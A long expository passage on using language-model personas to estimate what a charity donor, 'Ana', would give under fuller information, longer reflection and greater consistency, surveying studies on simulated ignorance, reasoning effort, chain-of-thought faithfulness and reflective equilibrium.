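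Ana's question has no correct answer, so nobody can detect a leak by checking whether she is right too often. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead paired obscure real things with invented ones that looked similar, such as psyllium husk (a dietary supplement) and "Psyllyer humb". A persona who has never heard of either should rate them about the same. When asked directly, the personas never claimed to know the real item. But on a seven-point scale, they rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points above the invented ones, on average across five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families.

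The gap was much smaller, 0.05 points, for civic organisations, the items most like charities. Organisations with bad reputations also scored 0.24 points above their invented counterparts, which suggests a preference for real-sounding names more than knowledge of what the organisations did. Real people might share that preference. Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, so their result shows that the instruction to be ignorant doesn't fully work, but not how far the ratings are from those of ignorant people.

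The most encouraging results come from Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where a mirror is hidden, and a companion asks what they said. Zhang changed the hidden fact between two versions of each scene to subtract lucky guesses. Eleven open-weight models revealed the content of foreign-language speech at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and of speech the character couldn't hear at 72 points above. Most commercial models rarely revealed either. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below about 5, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 in one condition. These low rates sometimes depended on the format of the prompt, since a different layout and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points. When Zhang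 gave the open-weight models only what the character could observe, the leaks stopped completely.

These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, because Zhang hid facts in the prompt and counted replies that stated them. A model can keep a fact out of its reply and still give a rating influenced by it. Whoever writes the baseline prompt can leave out a charity's accounts, but can't remove what the model learned in training.

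An invented charity would solve part of this problem. No training text describes its accounts, so the baseline Ana can't know them, and any change in her answer must come from the writer's text. The encouraging tone of that text, rather than its figures, might cause the change, and the writer could test this by reversing the figures. The model's general knowledge of charities would still affect both answers.

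In one way, Ana is also easier for a model to play than a fifth-grader is, because her profile states her doubtful belief outright. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models before chat training can reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them. So the baseline Ana will probably complain about waste, but it is less certain that her percentage will be as low as the complaint implies.

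The measured shift can also be too large. This happens if the model turns the present Ana into a caricature who gives nothing, which makes λ negative. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model playing someone who reads charts badly doesn't struggle with the chart. It writes what usually accompanies descriptions of such people, and few people who can't read a bar chart write about it. Similarly, the model may have learned about uninformed donors largely from well-informed authors. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), simulated patients matched the answers of better-educated people 85.4% of the time and those of less-educated people 72.6% of the time, perhaps because educated people answer more alike. The tests of simulated ignorance suggest that a shift that is too small is more likely, but none measured λ for a question like Ana's.

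### Choosing what Ana learns

Even a writer who isn't trying to raise Ana's percentage makes choices about values when he picks her facts.

Ana's belief that charities waste most of their money could mean that they spend it on offices and salaries, or that they achieve very little with it. The mosquito-net charity's accounts address only the first claim, because a charity can spend 86% of its income on a useless programme. Donors often confuse the two. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, found misconceptions about overhead costs, disaster relief, splitting a donation between charities, and whether local or foreign charities do more good. A prompt that supplies only overhead figures may correct Ana's belief about spending but encourage the common mistake of judging charities by their overheads.

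A writer could instead supply facts about results. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much happiness they produce per dollar, reports that donors think the best charities do about three times as much good as the average one, while its own estimate is about 1,000 times. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities’ effectiveness*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues also concluded from six studies that people greatly underestimate the difference. The participants were members of the public, students, experts and effective altruists (people who try to give where their money does the most good).

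The figure of 1,000 depends on two choices. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) compared the average of its five best charities with a typical charity in a rich country such as the United Kingdom. A comparison among charities that all work in poor countries would probably give a smaller number. The institute also measured the good a charity does by its effect on wellbeing, so the comparison wouldn't help a donor who wants to save a dying language. Giving Ana this figure as the relevant fact suggests that a stranger's happiness counts as much as a neighbour's, but whether it does is part of what she is asking.

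Even if Ana accepts the figure, she can't tell from it how much to give. Suppose she earns €30,000 and gives her 1%, or €300, to a typical charity in her own country. By the institute's estimate, €300 for one of the best charities would do as much good as €300,000 for the charity she supports now. She could conclude that each additional euro does so much good that she should give 5%. She could also move her €300 to the better charity, decide that it does plenty of good there, and stay at 1%. The estimate even supports her suspicion of waste, because if a typical charity achieves a thousandth of what the same money could achieve elsewhere, it wastes almost all of it by that standard.

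Other true facts would pull her in other directions. The figures in the last two rows of this table are invented.

| Fact supplied | Likely effect on Ana's answer | What the choice of this fact assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A charity spends 5% of its income on fundraising | Weakens her belief about waste | Low overheads are a sign of a good charity |
| The best charities do 1,000 times as much good as a typical one in a rich country | Raises the percentage, or only changes where she gives | Good means wellbeing, wherever people live |
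| Care for her mother may soon cost €1,800 a month | Lowers the percentage | Her family's future needs belong in the question |
| People with her income give 0.5% on average | Makes 1% look generous | What other people do is a fair standard |

The writer could reduce his own influence by asking Ana what she would like to know before she decides, and supplying only that. But she won't think to ask about the differences between charities if she doesn't know they are large. Alternatively, two people who disagree about what Ana owes to strangers could each choose ten facts, and the writer could run the prompt with each list and with both together. If all the runs give about 3%, the choice of facts hardly matters. If one list gives 2% and the other 8%, the two people's disagreement about values has affected the answer through the facts they chose, and the writer should report both figures.

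### Objections to full information

If a theory assumes that Ana knows every fact, nobody has to choose which facts to give her. This seems to avoid the problem, but several philosophers have argued that such theories have worse ones.

In a 1988 paper on Brandt's account, David Velleman objected to the requirement that a person picture the facts vividly. The same fact can take different forms, such as a statistic, a photograph or a story, and people react differently to each. Ana might feel little when she reads a table of malaria deaths and a great deal when she sees one sick child. Brandt's test needs a way to decide which reaction counts, and the vividness requirement doesn't provide one.

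A defender could reply that Ana should see the facts in every form, repeatedly, until the shock of the photograph wears off and her wishes stop changing. Brandt's procedure already includes repetition. But her concern might wear off along with the shock, and it isn't obvious how many repetitions are enough. The objection may be weaker if her wishes end up the same whichever form she sees last.

Velleman's objection applies fully to a prompt, because the writer has to give the facts some form. He can at least measure how much the form matters by supplying the same information as a table, as plain prose and as a letter from a nurse, and comparing how much each shifts the model's answers. The shifts may well differ, given how much the layout of a scene changed the behaviour of some of Zhang's models. Any difference would show the model's sensitivity to presentation, which may not match Ana's.

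Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asked how anyone could learn what all of her possible lives would be like. He argued that reports are not enough, because someone who has never had a certain kind of experience may be unable to grasp it from a description. Living all the lives doesn't work either, because living some of them rules out experiencing others. He gives the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what the wider society offers. Someone who remembers those alternatives can't experience that life from the inside. She might live each life without memories of the others and recover all the memories at the end, but she would have to compare the lives from a single point of view that belongs to none of them. Sobel thought that people's limits, which full information would remove, help shape what they can value at all.

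This is a serious problem for a theory that defines a good life by what a fully informed person would want, but it matters less for most actual decisions. Ana is choosing between quite similar lives, in which her family has a little more or less money. She can ask people who give 5% what it is like, or try giving 5% herself for three months. A theory that requires only that much information is no longer an account of every possible life, but it may still be a good guide to this choice.

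A prompt contains only reports, so the instruction "you have experienced every possible life" fails for Sobel's reason. It also fails because the model has lived none of those lives. The prompt that gives one charity's accounts avoids the objection, since Ana can understand a list of expenses without having a new kind of experience.

In a 1995 paper, Connie Rosati asked whether a fully informed version of a person would still be the same person, and why the actual person should accept her judgment. Taking in so much information would change someone's character, and might give them traits they would once have found repugnant. If Ana knew about every death she could have prevented, she might become kinder, or she might become cold because she could no longer bear to care.

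Railton asks the better-informed self for advice instead of an example. This helps only partly, since a cold adviser may still give cold advice. A more modest reply is to stop well short of full information. Ana is clearly still herself after reading one set of accounts, and she has no more reason to distrust her new opinion than any other she has formed by reading. She can also decide today which changes in herself she would accept from an adviser, although she may not foresee them all.

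Rosati's worry applies differently to a prompt, because no woman goes through the change. The model writes a new character each time, and Ana's five lines may influence the answer less as the pages about charities grow longer. The writer can check for this by asking both Anas questions unrelated to charity, such as whether to lend her brother money or move closer to her mother. If the informed Ana no longer puts her family first, the prompt has changed more than her knowledge, because the charity's accounts contain nothing about her family.

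## Thinking longer

Yudkowsky's clause "thought faster" describes a person who has the same facts but more time to think about them. Ana has probably never spent a whole evening considering how much she should give, and after a year of thinking about it she might answer differently.

A prompt writer can try to give Ana that time in three ways, which are less alike than the phrase "think longer" suggests. He can have the model generate more reasoning before it answers, have it criticize and revise an answer, or tell it that she has already reflected for years.

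### What the model does in each case

Given a prompt x, a model that writes notes first samples some reasoning r and then samples an answer a from text that contains both. The probability of an answer is therefore

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the notes the model could have written. A setting, often called reasoning effort, makes the notes longer or shorter without changing the prompt. Longer notes affect the answer through what they contain, such as a comparison, a rule or an objection that makes some answers more likely.

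Raising the effort on Ana's baseline prompt may not make her answers more reflective. That prompt asks what Ana would say today, so the model may use the extra notes to predict her present, unreflective answer more accurately. To get a more reflective answer, the writer also has to change the question, for example to what Ana would say after working through the reasons in the notes.

Criticism and revision takes several prompts. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had a model answer the same question several times independently, write a criticism of each answer, and then read all the answers and criticisms before answering again. For Ana, the last two steps could run together:

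> Here are four answers Ana gave when asked how much she should give to charity. For each one, write down its weakest reason and what Ana would say against it. Then answer the question again as Ana.

A story of reflection needs only one extra sentence:

> You are Ana. [Her five lines.] You have thought about this question for ten years. What percentage of your income should you give to charity, and why?

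The model does no more reasoning for this prompt than for the baseline prompt. Mentioning ten years of thinking adds a detail about the character, which makes the model more likely to write what people write when they describe long reflection. Those people have probably changed their minds more often than most, since few would publish an essay saying that they thought for ten years and kept their estimate at 1%.

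### More reasoning in the same model

The best-controlled studies keep the model the same and change only the effort setting. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, first with reasoning off or at its minimum and then at a fairly light setting. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur took the majority answer as the verdict. The verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes may be noise, because the three answers in a single mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

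The models' stated reasons changed more often. When they had to name the ethical theory behind each verdict, the theory they named changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. DeepSeek named utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, in 43% of answers without reasoning and 48% with reasoning. No model shifted towards a particular theory by enough to rule out chance.

Without reasoning, the five models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios, including ones about editing the genes of embryos and pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. On these 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 agreed with it. Madur warns that this increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Some of the increase would also appear by chance, because these were the scenarios where the models had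 initially disagreed. On four of the other 79 scenarios, where all five models had agreed, one model disagreed with the rest after reasoning.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested language models on 20 moral dilemmas over 1.35 million trials. The models rated each course of action on many differently worded scales, and Huang combined the ratings into a stance from −1 (firmly for keeping a moral rule) to +1 (firmly for breaking it for the greater good). Claude Opus 5's stance differed by only 0.06 between no reasoning and maximum reasoning.

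Reasoning had a larger effect on how much the wording mattered. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A "yes" to one question should go with a "no" to the other. On a scale where 0 means no such inconsistency and −1 or +1 is the extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning, and reasoning brought it 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.4 Mini became less consistent with reasoning, moving from 0.01 to 0.19, then falling back to 0.11 at its highest setting. A yes-or-no answer can therefore change after more reasoning because the model is less biased toward saying "no", even though its stance is the same. Asking Ana for a percentage avoids this particular problem.

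The name of a setting is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of Huang's trials. In Madur's study, average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude, about two sentences, to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Anyone who reports that Ana's answer didn't change at a higher setting should first check that the model produced more reasoning tokens.

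### Where longer reasoning changes more

Answers can change much more when a quick rule favours one choice and a comparison of consequences favours another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 285 prompts of this kind for *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. In one, a healthy girl is playing safely in ankle-deep seawater while a camera is being ruined in the same water. A robot must choose which to help first, and the other must wait 30 seconds.

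Four human raters chose the object every time. Their unanimity is less striking than it looks, because five reviewers had already screened the prompts and indicated whether they would deal with the object first. Most of the models, however, often chose the person or animal until they had more reasoning:

| Model | Person or animal first, least reasoning | Person or animal first, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
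| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32.0% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1% | 2.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.9% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.1% | 7.5% |

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop came between no reasoning and low effort, which brought the rate down to 6.4%. At the four higher settings, the rate was between 2.5% and 3.7%. Li, Chen and colleagues claim only that the camera faces the greater damage, not that saving it first is the morally correct choice.

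In Ana's case, "her family comes first" could play the same role as "people before property" does here. With more reasoning, the model might compare what €50 does for her family with what it does for a stranger, and would then probably raise her percentage. Or it might compare the risks to her family more carefully and lower it. The experiment had no personas and asked for no amounts, so it can't show which is more likely.

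In a study of medical decisions, reasoning did not bring models closer to what most people choose. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has, for example, drunk heavily. Most people give the kidney to the other patient. The models mostly preferred to decide at random, and reasoning, if anything, strengthened that preference. Reasoning also led most models to hold the patient who drank more responsible, which brought them closer to people's judgments of blame.

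Other researchers have suggested that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. Himmelreich's *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the test with four models and four wordings. When asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time if the prompt only named the problem and 100% of the time if it described the scene. The low figure came largely from refusals and evasive answers.

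The suggestion had more support in the footbridge case. When the prompt described the scene, the reasoning model o3-mini endorsed pushing the man in 71% of answers and o3, also a reasoning model, in 43%, while the two models without reasoning never did. But when Himmelreich asked whether pushing was "morally permissible", GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning mode, said yes 92% of the time and o3 only 9%. The models also differ in training, which may explain these results better than the length of their reasoning.

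Himmelreich also found that the same version of GPT-4o fell from 30% to 14% in nine days on an identical trolley prompt. If someone tests Ana at low effort on Monday and at high effort the following week, a change in the service could look like the effect of reflection. Alternating the two settings on the same day would prevent this.

### Telling the model that time has passed

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested how a model's answers change when the prompt mentions time and when the model does more reasoning. The task was to judge whether someone had broken a rule. Under a rule that bans shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording but not the purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse. People give more weight to the purpose when they must answer quickly,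 and more to the wording when they must wait a few seconds.

Nunes and colleagues told models to answer quickly or after a pause, although neither instruction changes how long a model has. The instructions didn't change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation in 54% of the cases like the new shoes when told to hurry and 70% when told to wait, a shift in the same direction as people's. Claude 3 also shifted as people do on those cases, but it shifted the opposite way from people on cases like the dirty feet. Of four newer, smaller models, two shifted as people do and two gave more weight to purpose after a pause, and these effects were much less stable than the main results when the surrounding instructions changed.

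Changing the models' actual reasoning effort had different effects. Three of five models showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to the rule's wording as its effort rose, whereas people give the wording more weight after waiting. GPT-OSS 120B found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low.

So telling the model that Ana has reflected and giving it more room to reason could move her answer in opposite directions. The story could still be useful if the model had learned how people like Ana change over ten years, because its answer would then be a forecast, and possibly a good one. Psychologists have measured how a few seconds' delay changes judgments about rules, and their results may be in the training text. But there is much less evidence about how ten years of thought change someone who gives 1%, distrusts charities and wishes she were more generous.

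### Criticism and the pull towards neutrality

Researchers in 2024 tested criticism and revision mostly on questions with known answers. Li, Yang and Ettinger found that the method raised GPT-3.5's score for matching reference answers from 66.8 to 72.8 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several texts, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. When the model read the four drafts without any criticisms, accuracy was 80.8%, so the criticisms seem to have caused the drop. The criticisms helped most when the drafts were mostly wrong and tended to hurt when the drafts were already right.

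Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, found that small changes in wording could reverse the effect of asking a model to reflect on its answer. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.1% at first, 63.7% when told to reflect critically on its answer, and 52.5% when told to check whether the answer was wrong. The instruction to reflect critically lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 55.6% to 43.4%.

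A request to find fault probably suggests that there is a fault. A model asked to name the weakest reason for an answer of 1% may raise the answer simply because it was asked. The prompt writer can check this by making the same request about drafts with answers of 1% and drafts with answers of 10%. If criticism raises the low answers and lowers the high ones, it may only be pulling every answer towards the middle.

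In the same paper, Liu and colleagues collected 600 short answers about American policy, half partisan and half moderate, and had each model sort them. GPT-4o-mini labelled all the partisan answers as partisan and 87.7% of the moderate ones as moderate. This is the best-known result on neutrality, and the paper reports it as a "100% reduction" in partisan answers. The model only sorted the answers and didn't rewrite any of them, though a company could use such a filter to withhold partisan ones. Gemini identified only 44.0% of the partisan answers, and the results again depended on the wording.

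The moderate answers were also easy to recognise. The researchers had obtained them by asking for both Democratic and Republican viewpoints, so many must have named both parties. The result shows that GPT-4o-mini could identify one-sided writing, but not that thinking longer makes a model's opinions neutral. There is no reason why good reflection should, since someone could study tax policy for a year and end up more firmly partisan.

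The kidney decisions are more relevant, because the researchers switched reasoning on instead of asking the models to reflect. The models mostly left the choice to chance with or without reasoning, and reasoning, if anything, made them do so more often. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable moral commitment in the models. It could also be a habit, since longer notes leave more room for a principle that developers trained the model to respect, such as not holding a patient's past against him. In either case, Ana may not share the model's commitment.

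*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to separating a cue from the reasoning that follows it. Two models, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, sometimes acted against their own moral judgments. Having them think about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to those judgments, more so than an unrelated task of the same length. On OLMo-3, just naming the moral norm achieved about a third of the effect (plausible range 18% to 64%). OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the limit only 8% of the time, so this measures interrupted reasoning.

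The same comparison would work for Ana with four versions of her prompt. These averages are invented:

| Version | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no reasoning | 1.4% |
| "Answer after careful reflection", no reasoning | 4.0% |
| Reasoning about an unrelated puzzle, then the baseline question | 1.5% |
| Reasoning about Ana's reasons, without the word "reflection" | 4.5% |

Here the word alone raises the answer by 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 when the model reasons. The reasoning might still be sound, but the model reaches nearly the same figure without it, so the writer couldn't credit the rise to anything Ana would discover by thinking. He would have a much better case if the word alone had left the answer at 1.5%.

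### The order in which Ana meets the arguments

Even perfect reasoning might not lead to a single answer. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility that the conclusions a person reaches through reflection depend on the order in which she meets the arguments. If they do, there may be no definite answer to what Ana would think after full reflection.

Suppose Ana is going to hear two arguments. One is that distance makes no difference to what people owe a dying child, and it would persuade her to raise her giving from 1% to 5%. The other is that a family needs to plan, so she should keep giving whatever she gives now and not reopen the question. She ends up at 5% if she hears the distance argument first, but stays at 1% if she hears the planning argument first, because she has then already decided not to reconsider.

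Going over the arguments again wouldn't help, because both endpoints are stable. A reasoner could avoid many effects of order by reserving judgment until she has heard everything, and a defender of extrapolation could sensibly recommend this. But there is always another argument she might hear. The argument about planning is also partly an argument against keeping the question open, so requiring her to ignore it until the end would favor one side.

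Another reply is to count only the conclusions that nearly every order reaches, much as Yudkowsky wanted to act only where the extrapolation converges. For Ana this yields "at least 1%", and she already gives 1%. Or she could choose today how she wants to reflect, although she would be choosing before she knew what the arguments were. Railton's view would allow both endpoints to be equally good for her. A range from 1% to 5% may be acceptable for practical advice, since it is still informative. Having two endpoints is a bigger problem for a theory on which the extrapolated answer makes an amount right, because nothing about Ana determines which endpoint is the right one.

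A writer can test how far the order matters to the model's version of Ana. He writes the two arguments at equal length and puts them after her five lines, with distance first in 40 runs and planning first in another 40. The model gives a percentage only at the end. The effect of order is

D = E[A | distance, then planning] − E[A | planning, then distance]

If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of D is √((3² + 3²) / 40), or about 0.7 percentage points. Sampling noise could then easily explain a difference of half a point, but not one of 3 points.

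A clear difference between the groups could still come from how the model reads rather than how Ana reflects. Himmelreich found that changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" raised o3's share of "No" answers about the footbridge from 40% to 66%, even though the swap added no argument. To check for a similar effect, the writer can show the model both arguments again in the opposite order and ask for a new percentage. If the difference disappears or reverses, the model was probably giving more weight to whatever it read last. A difference that persists looks more like Carlsmith's problem, but the model may also be staying consistent with its first answer.

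Four arguments can be ordered in 24 ways and ten in 3,628,800, so a longer test would have to sample the orders at random. No version of the test can show what the real Ana would do. To find that out, researchers would need many people with views like hers, each hearing the arguments in a random order.

### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful when the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Notes can be sensible and relevant without being faithful. For example, the model might write that Ana gives 5% because one charity's accounts reassured her, when something else led it to that answer. In the forecasting test of simulated ignorance, nearly all the written reasoning stayed within the cutoff date, but the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge.

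Editing the notes gives better evidence of whether they affect the answer than reading them does. In the experiment with the girl and the camera, Li, Chen and colleagues stopped four open-weight models partway through their notes, inserted a sentence and let them continue. A sentence saying that living beings take priority over property raised the share of answers that put the person or animal first by 19 to 38 percentage points, compared with a neutral sentence. A reminder that the object faced the greater damage moved choices towards the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points. Removing priority claims that three of the models had written lowered the share by 10 to 15 points, so the answers depended at least partly on the notes.

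The researchers also had the models assess each side's risk before choosing, then removed those assessments from the conversation. Removing the assessments reduced choices of the object by about 16 points in dots3-note-prev but made no detectable difference in Qwen3.5-27B. On eight scenes chosen because models so often put the person or animal first, Qwen with reasoning assessed the risks correctly every time and still put the person or animal first in 58% of conversations. Someone reading the conversation couldn't tell how much the risk assessment affected the choice.

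Training can also change a model's explanations more than its choices. Raw and fine-tuned versions of two smaller Qwen models put the person or animal first about equally often. Among matched answers that made this choice, 44% from the raw models cited a general rule about protecting life, compared with 83% from the fine-tuned models.

High-minded reasoning doesn't guarantee a well-considered answer either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted models' reasoning about six dilemmas by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The reasoning fell in the two highest stages, but the stage didn't determine what the model chose to do, which depended much more on the dilemma. If the notes on Ana appeal to the equal worth of all human beings, that may reflect how models write more than why the answer was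 5%.

Many users can't see the full notes, because some companies show only a summary. The text they can see is also hard to check automatically. Madur searched it for words typical of each ethical theory, such as "utilitarian". Three models used such words in nearly every case, but Claude did so in only 25 of 286, because it tended to paraphrase moral ideas.

The writer can run the editing test on Ana with an open-weight model. He takes notes that lead to 5%, replaces the sentence about the reassuring accounts with a neutral one of the same length, and lets the model finish 40 times. Then he restores that sentence and does the same with another, such as "A thoughtful person in her position would give about 5%." If removing the accounts lowers the average to 2%, they contributed to the 5%. If the average falls only when he replaces the sentence about the thoughtful person, the figure came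 from that sentence.

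## Being more consistent

A year of thinking might show Ana that two of her beliefs conflict. She would ruin a good coat to save a drowning child, yet she keeps 99% of her income while other children die of causes that money can prevent. Yudkowsky's formula has no separate clause for consistency, though his machine is supposed to hold back when someone's wishes are too muddled.

The shortest prompt for this condition only describes it:

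> You are Ana, but perfectly consistent. [Her five lines.] What percentage of your income should you give to charity, and why?

The instruction to be "perfectly consistent" requires the model to remove the conflict but doesn't specify which belief to change. Ana could become consistent either by giving more or by deciding that she never had to save the child.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a standard method for resolving such conflicts, which Nelson Goodman described in 1955 in a discussion of logic. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that people justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and justify the rules by showing that they agree with judgments about particular inferences. Although this is circular, it lets people change a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and reject a tempting inference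 if it breaks a rule they won't give up.

John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes narrow and wide versions. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that fit the judgments she already has, and changes them only slightly. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She may then give up any of her initial judgments.

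Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, added that a background theory must have some support of its own. Suppose Ana defends her 1% with a theory that duties weaken with distance. If she believes the theory only because 1% feels like enough, it gives the 1% no further support.

### A procedure for the prompt

A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), sets out the narrow version as a recipe that starts with collecting moral judgments, filtering them and proposing principles. A prompt can continue from there:

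> Here are five lines about Ana. [Her five lines.]
>
> 1. List the moral judgments these lines commit her to. Say how firmly she seems to hold each one.
> 2. State principles that would explain as many of these judgments as possible.
> 3. List every conflict between a principle and a judgment, or between two judgments.
> 4. For each conflict, list at least three repairs. Include one that changes a judgment, one that changes a principle and one that changes a factual belief.
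> 5. Choose the repair that Ana would accept most readily, and say why.
> 6. Repeat from step 2 until nothing changes. Then state the percentage she should give.

Step 4 calls for different kinds of repair because the adjustment can be to judgments, principles or background theories, as *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) notes. Without that instruction, the model might always change the judgment that looks least generous.

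The first step requires choosing which judgments to list. "She gives 1% of her income to charity" describes a habit, so the model has to infer that Ana thinks 1% is enough. Her wish to be more generous suggests that she has doubts. Rawls allowed people to discard judgments they make with hesitation, and by that rule the model could drop "1% is enough" before it looks for conflicts. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment at the start, since the later steps will probably remove it if it is weak. A writer who wants to give Ana's present view a fair chance should keep it on the list.

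### Three consistent Anas

Suppose again that Ana earns €30,000 a year and that her coat cost €150. She has now read the mosquito-net charity's accounts and trusts it, so doubts about waste no longer explain her 1%.

In step 2, the model might propose that Ana must help save a child's life whenever she can do it by giving up something she can easily do without. This explains why she would ruin the coat. It conflicts with the judgment that 1% is enough, because she could easily do without another €150. Here are three repairs:

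| What Ana changes | The principle she ends up with | What she gives each year |
|---|---|---|
| She limits the principle to emergencies | "I must rescue a child in front of me. Helping children far away is good but optional." | €300 (1%) |
| She limits the sacrifice | "I must give up the price of a coat every month for children anywhere." | €1,800 (6%) |
| She gives up the judgment that 1% is enough | "I must help children anywhere until giving more would cut into what my family needs." | €4,500 (15%), if her family needs €25,500 |

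All three Anas would ruin the coat, all three put their families first, and none contradicts herself. The first can still wish she were more generous, because people often admire conduct they don't think they owe anyone.

Each repair also has a weak point. The first needs a reason why being nearby matters so much, the interval in the second could just as well be a week or a year, and the third depends on what counts as a need. A critic could cite these weaknesses to favor one repair over another, but would then be arguing about which principle is more plausible. A fourth Ana could decide that saving the drowning child was kind but never required, which would let her give any amount, including nothing.

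Consistency rules out some positions. For example, Ana can't consistently believe that she must help whenever it is easy, that giving another €150 would be easy, and that she has no duty to give it. But consistency still allows at least three amounts between 1% and 15%, so either Ana or the model has to choose one.

### How the choice gets made

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer program, which makes this choice visible. The program alternates between two steps. It picks the theory that best fits the person's current commitments, then adjusts the commitments to that theory, and stops when neither step changes anything. It compares possible positions by a score:

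Z = α₁ · account + α₂ · systematicity + α₃ · faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Systematicity is higher when the theory has fewer principles and they have more consequences. Faithfulness is higher when the person keeps more of what she believed at the start. The weights on these three measures add up to 1.

Suppose, using invented scores, that the first and third repairs both score 1 for account. The first scores 0.4 for systematicity, because it needs separate rules for near and far, and 1 for faithfulness. The third scores 0.8 for systematicity and 0.6 for faithfulness. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. With those weights, the third repair totals 0.85 and the first 0.67, so Ana gives 15%. If the weight on systematicity falls to 0.25 and the weight on faithfulness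 rises to 0.40, the first repair totals 0.85 and the third 0.79, so she gives 1%.

Even fixed weights may not determine a single answer. In one of the program's examples, a person starts with five commitments that don't contradict one another. One principle explains three of them and contradicts a fourth, and a rival principle does the same with a different selection. The two resulting positions score equally well, so the program picks one at random. Either way, the person ends up denying one of her initial beliefs, although they were already consistent. The score also rewards simplicity, which Ana may not value.

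The program always stops, because the score never falls and the number of possible positions is finite. In 500 runs from random starting points, it stopped at a best-scoring position 95% of the time. A chat model that follows the six steps has no such guarantee. It doesn't calculate a score, and after one round it may generate a statement that nothing is left to change.

Step 5 of the prompt leaves the choice of repair to the model. The writer can find out what the model tends to choose by running the prompt 40 times and counting the repairs. If 31 runs put a limit on the sacrifice, the resulting 6% reflects the model's tendency to compromise as much as anything in the five lines. Ana may have some idea how she weighs simplicity against her present beliefs, which the five lines don't mention, so the writer could instead stop after step 4 and show her the list. She would then choose as she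 is now, with whatever selfishness or guilt she has today, and a defender of extrapolation might object that this defeats the purpose.

### How consistent the models are

The procedure also assumes that the model can keep track of what follows from a judgment. Researchers disagree about how consistent models are when they answer as themselves.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) report an early, fairly favourable result in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* With GPT-4's help, they wrote more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, then compared a model's answers across rewordings of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations into four languages. On their scale, 0 means the answers never change and about 0.46 means a complete switch between yes and no. Llama 3 was more consistent than human participants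 across related questions, averaging 0.19 compared with their 0.29. Both were consistent about women's rights and inconsistent about euthanasia.

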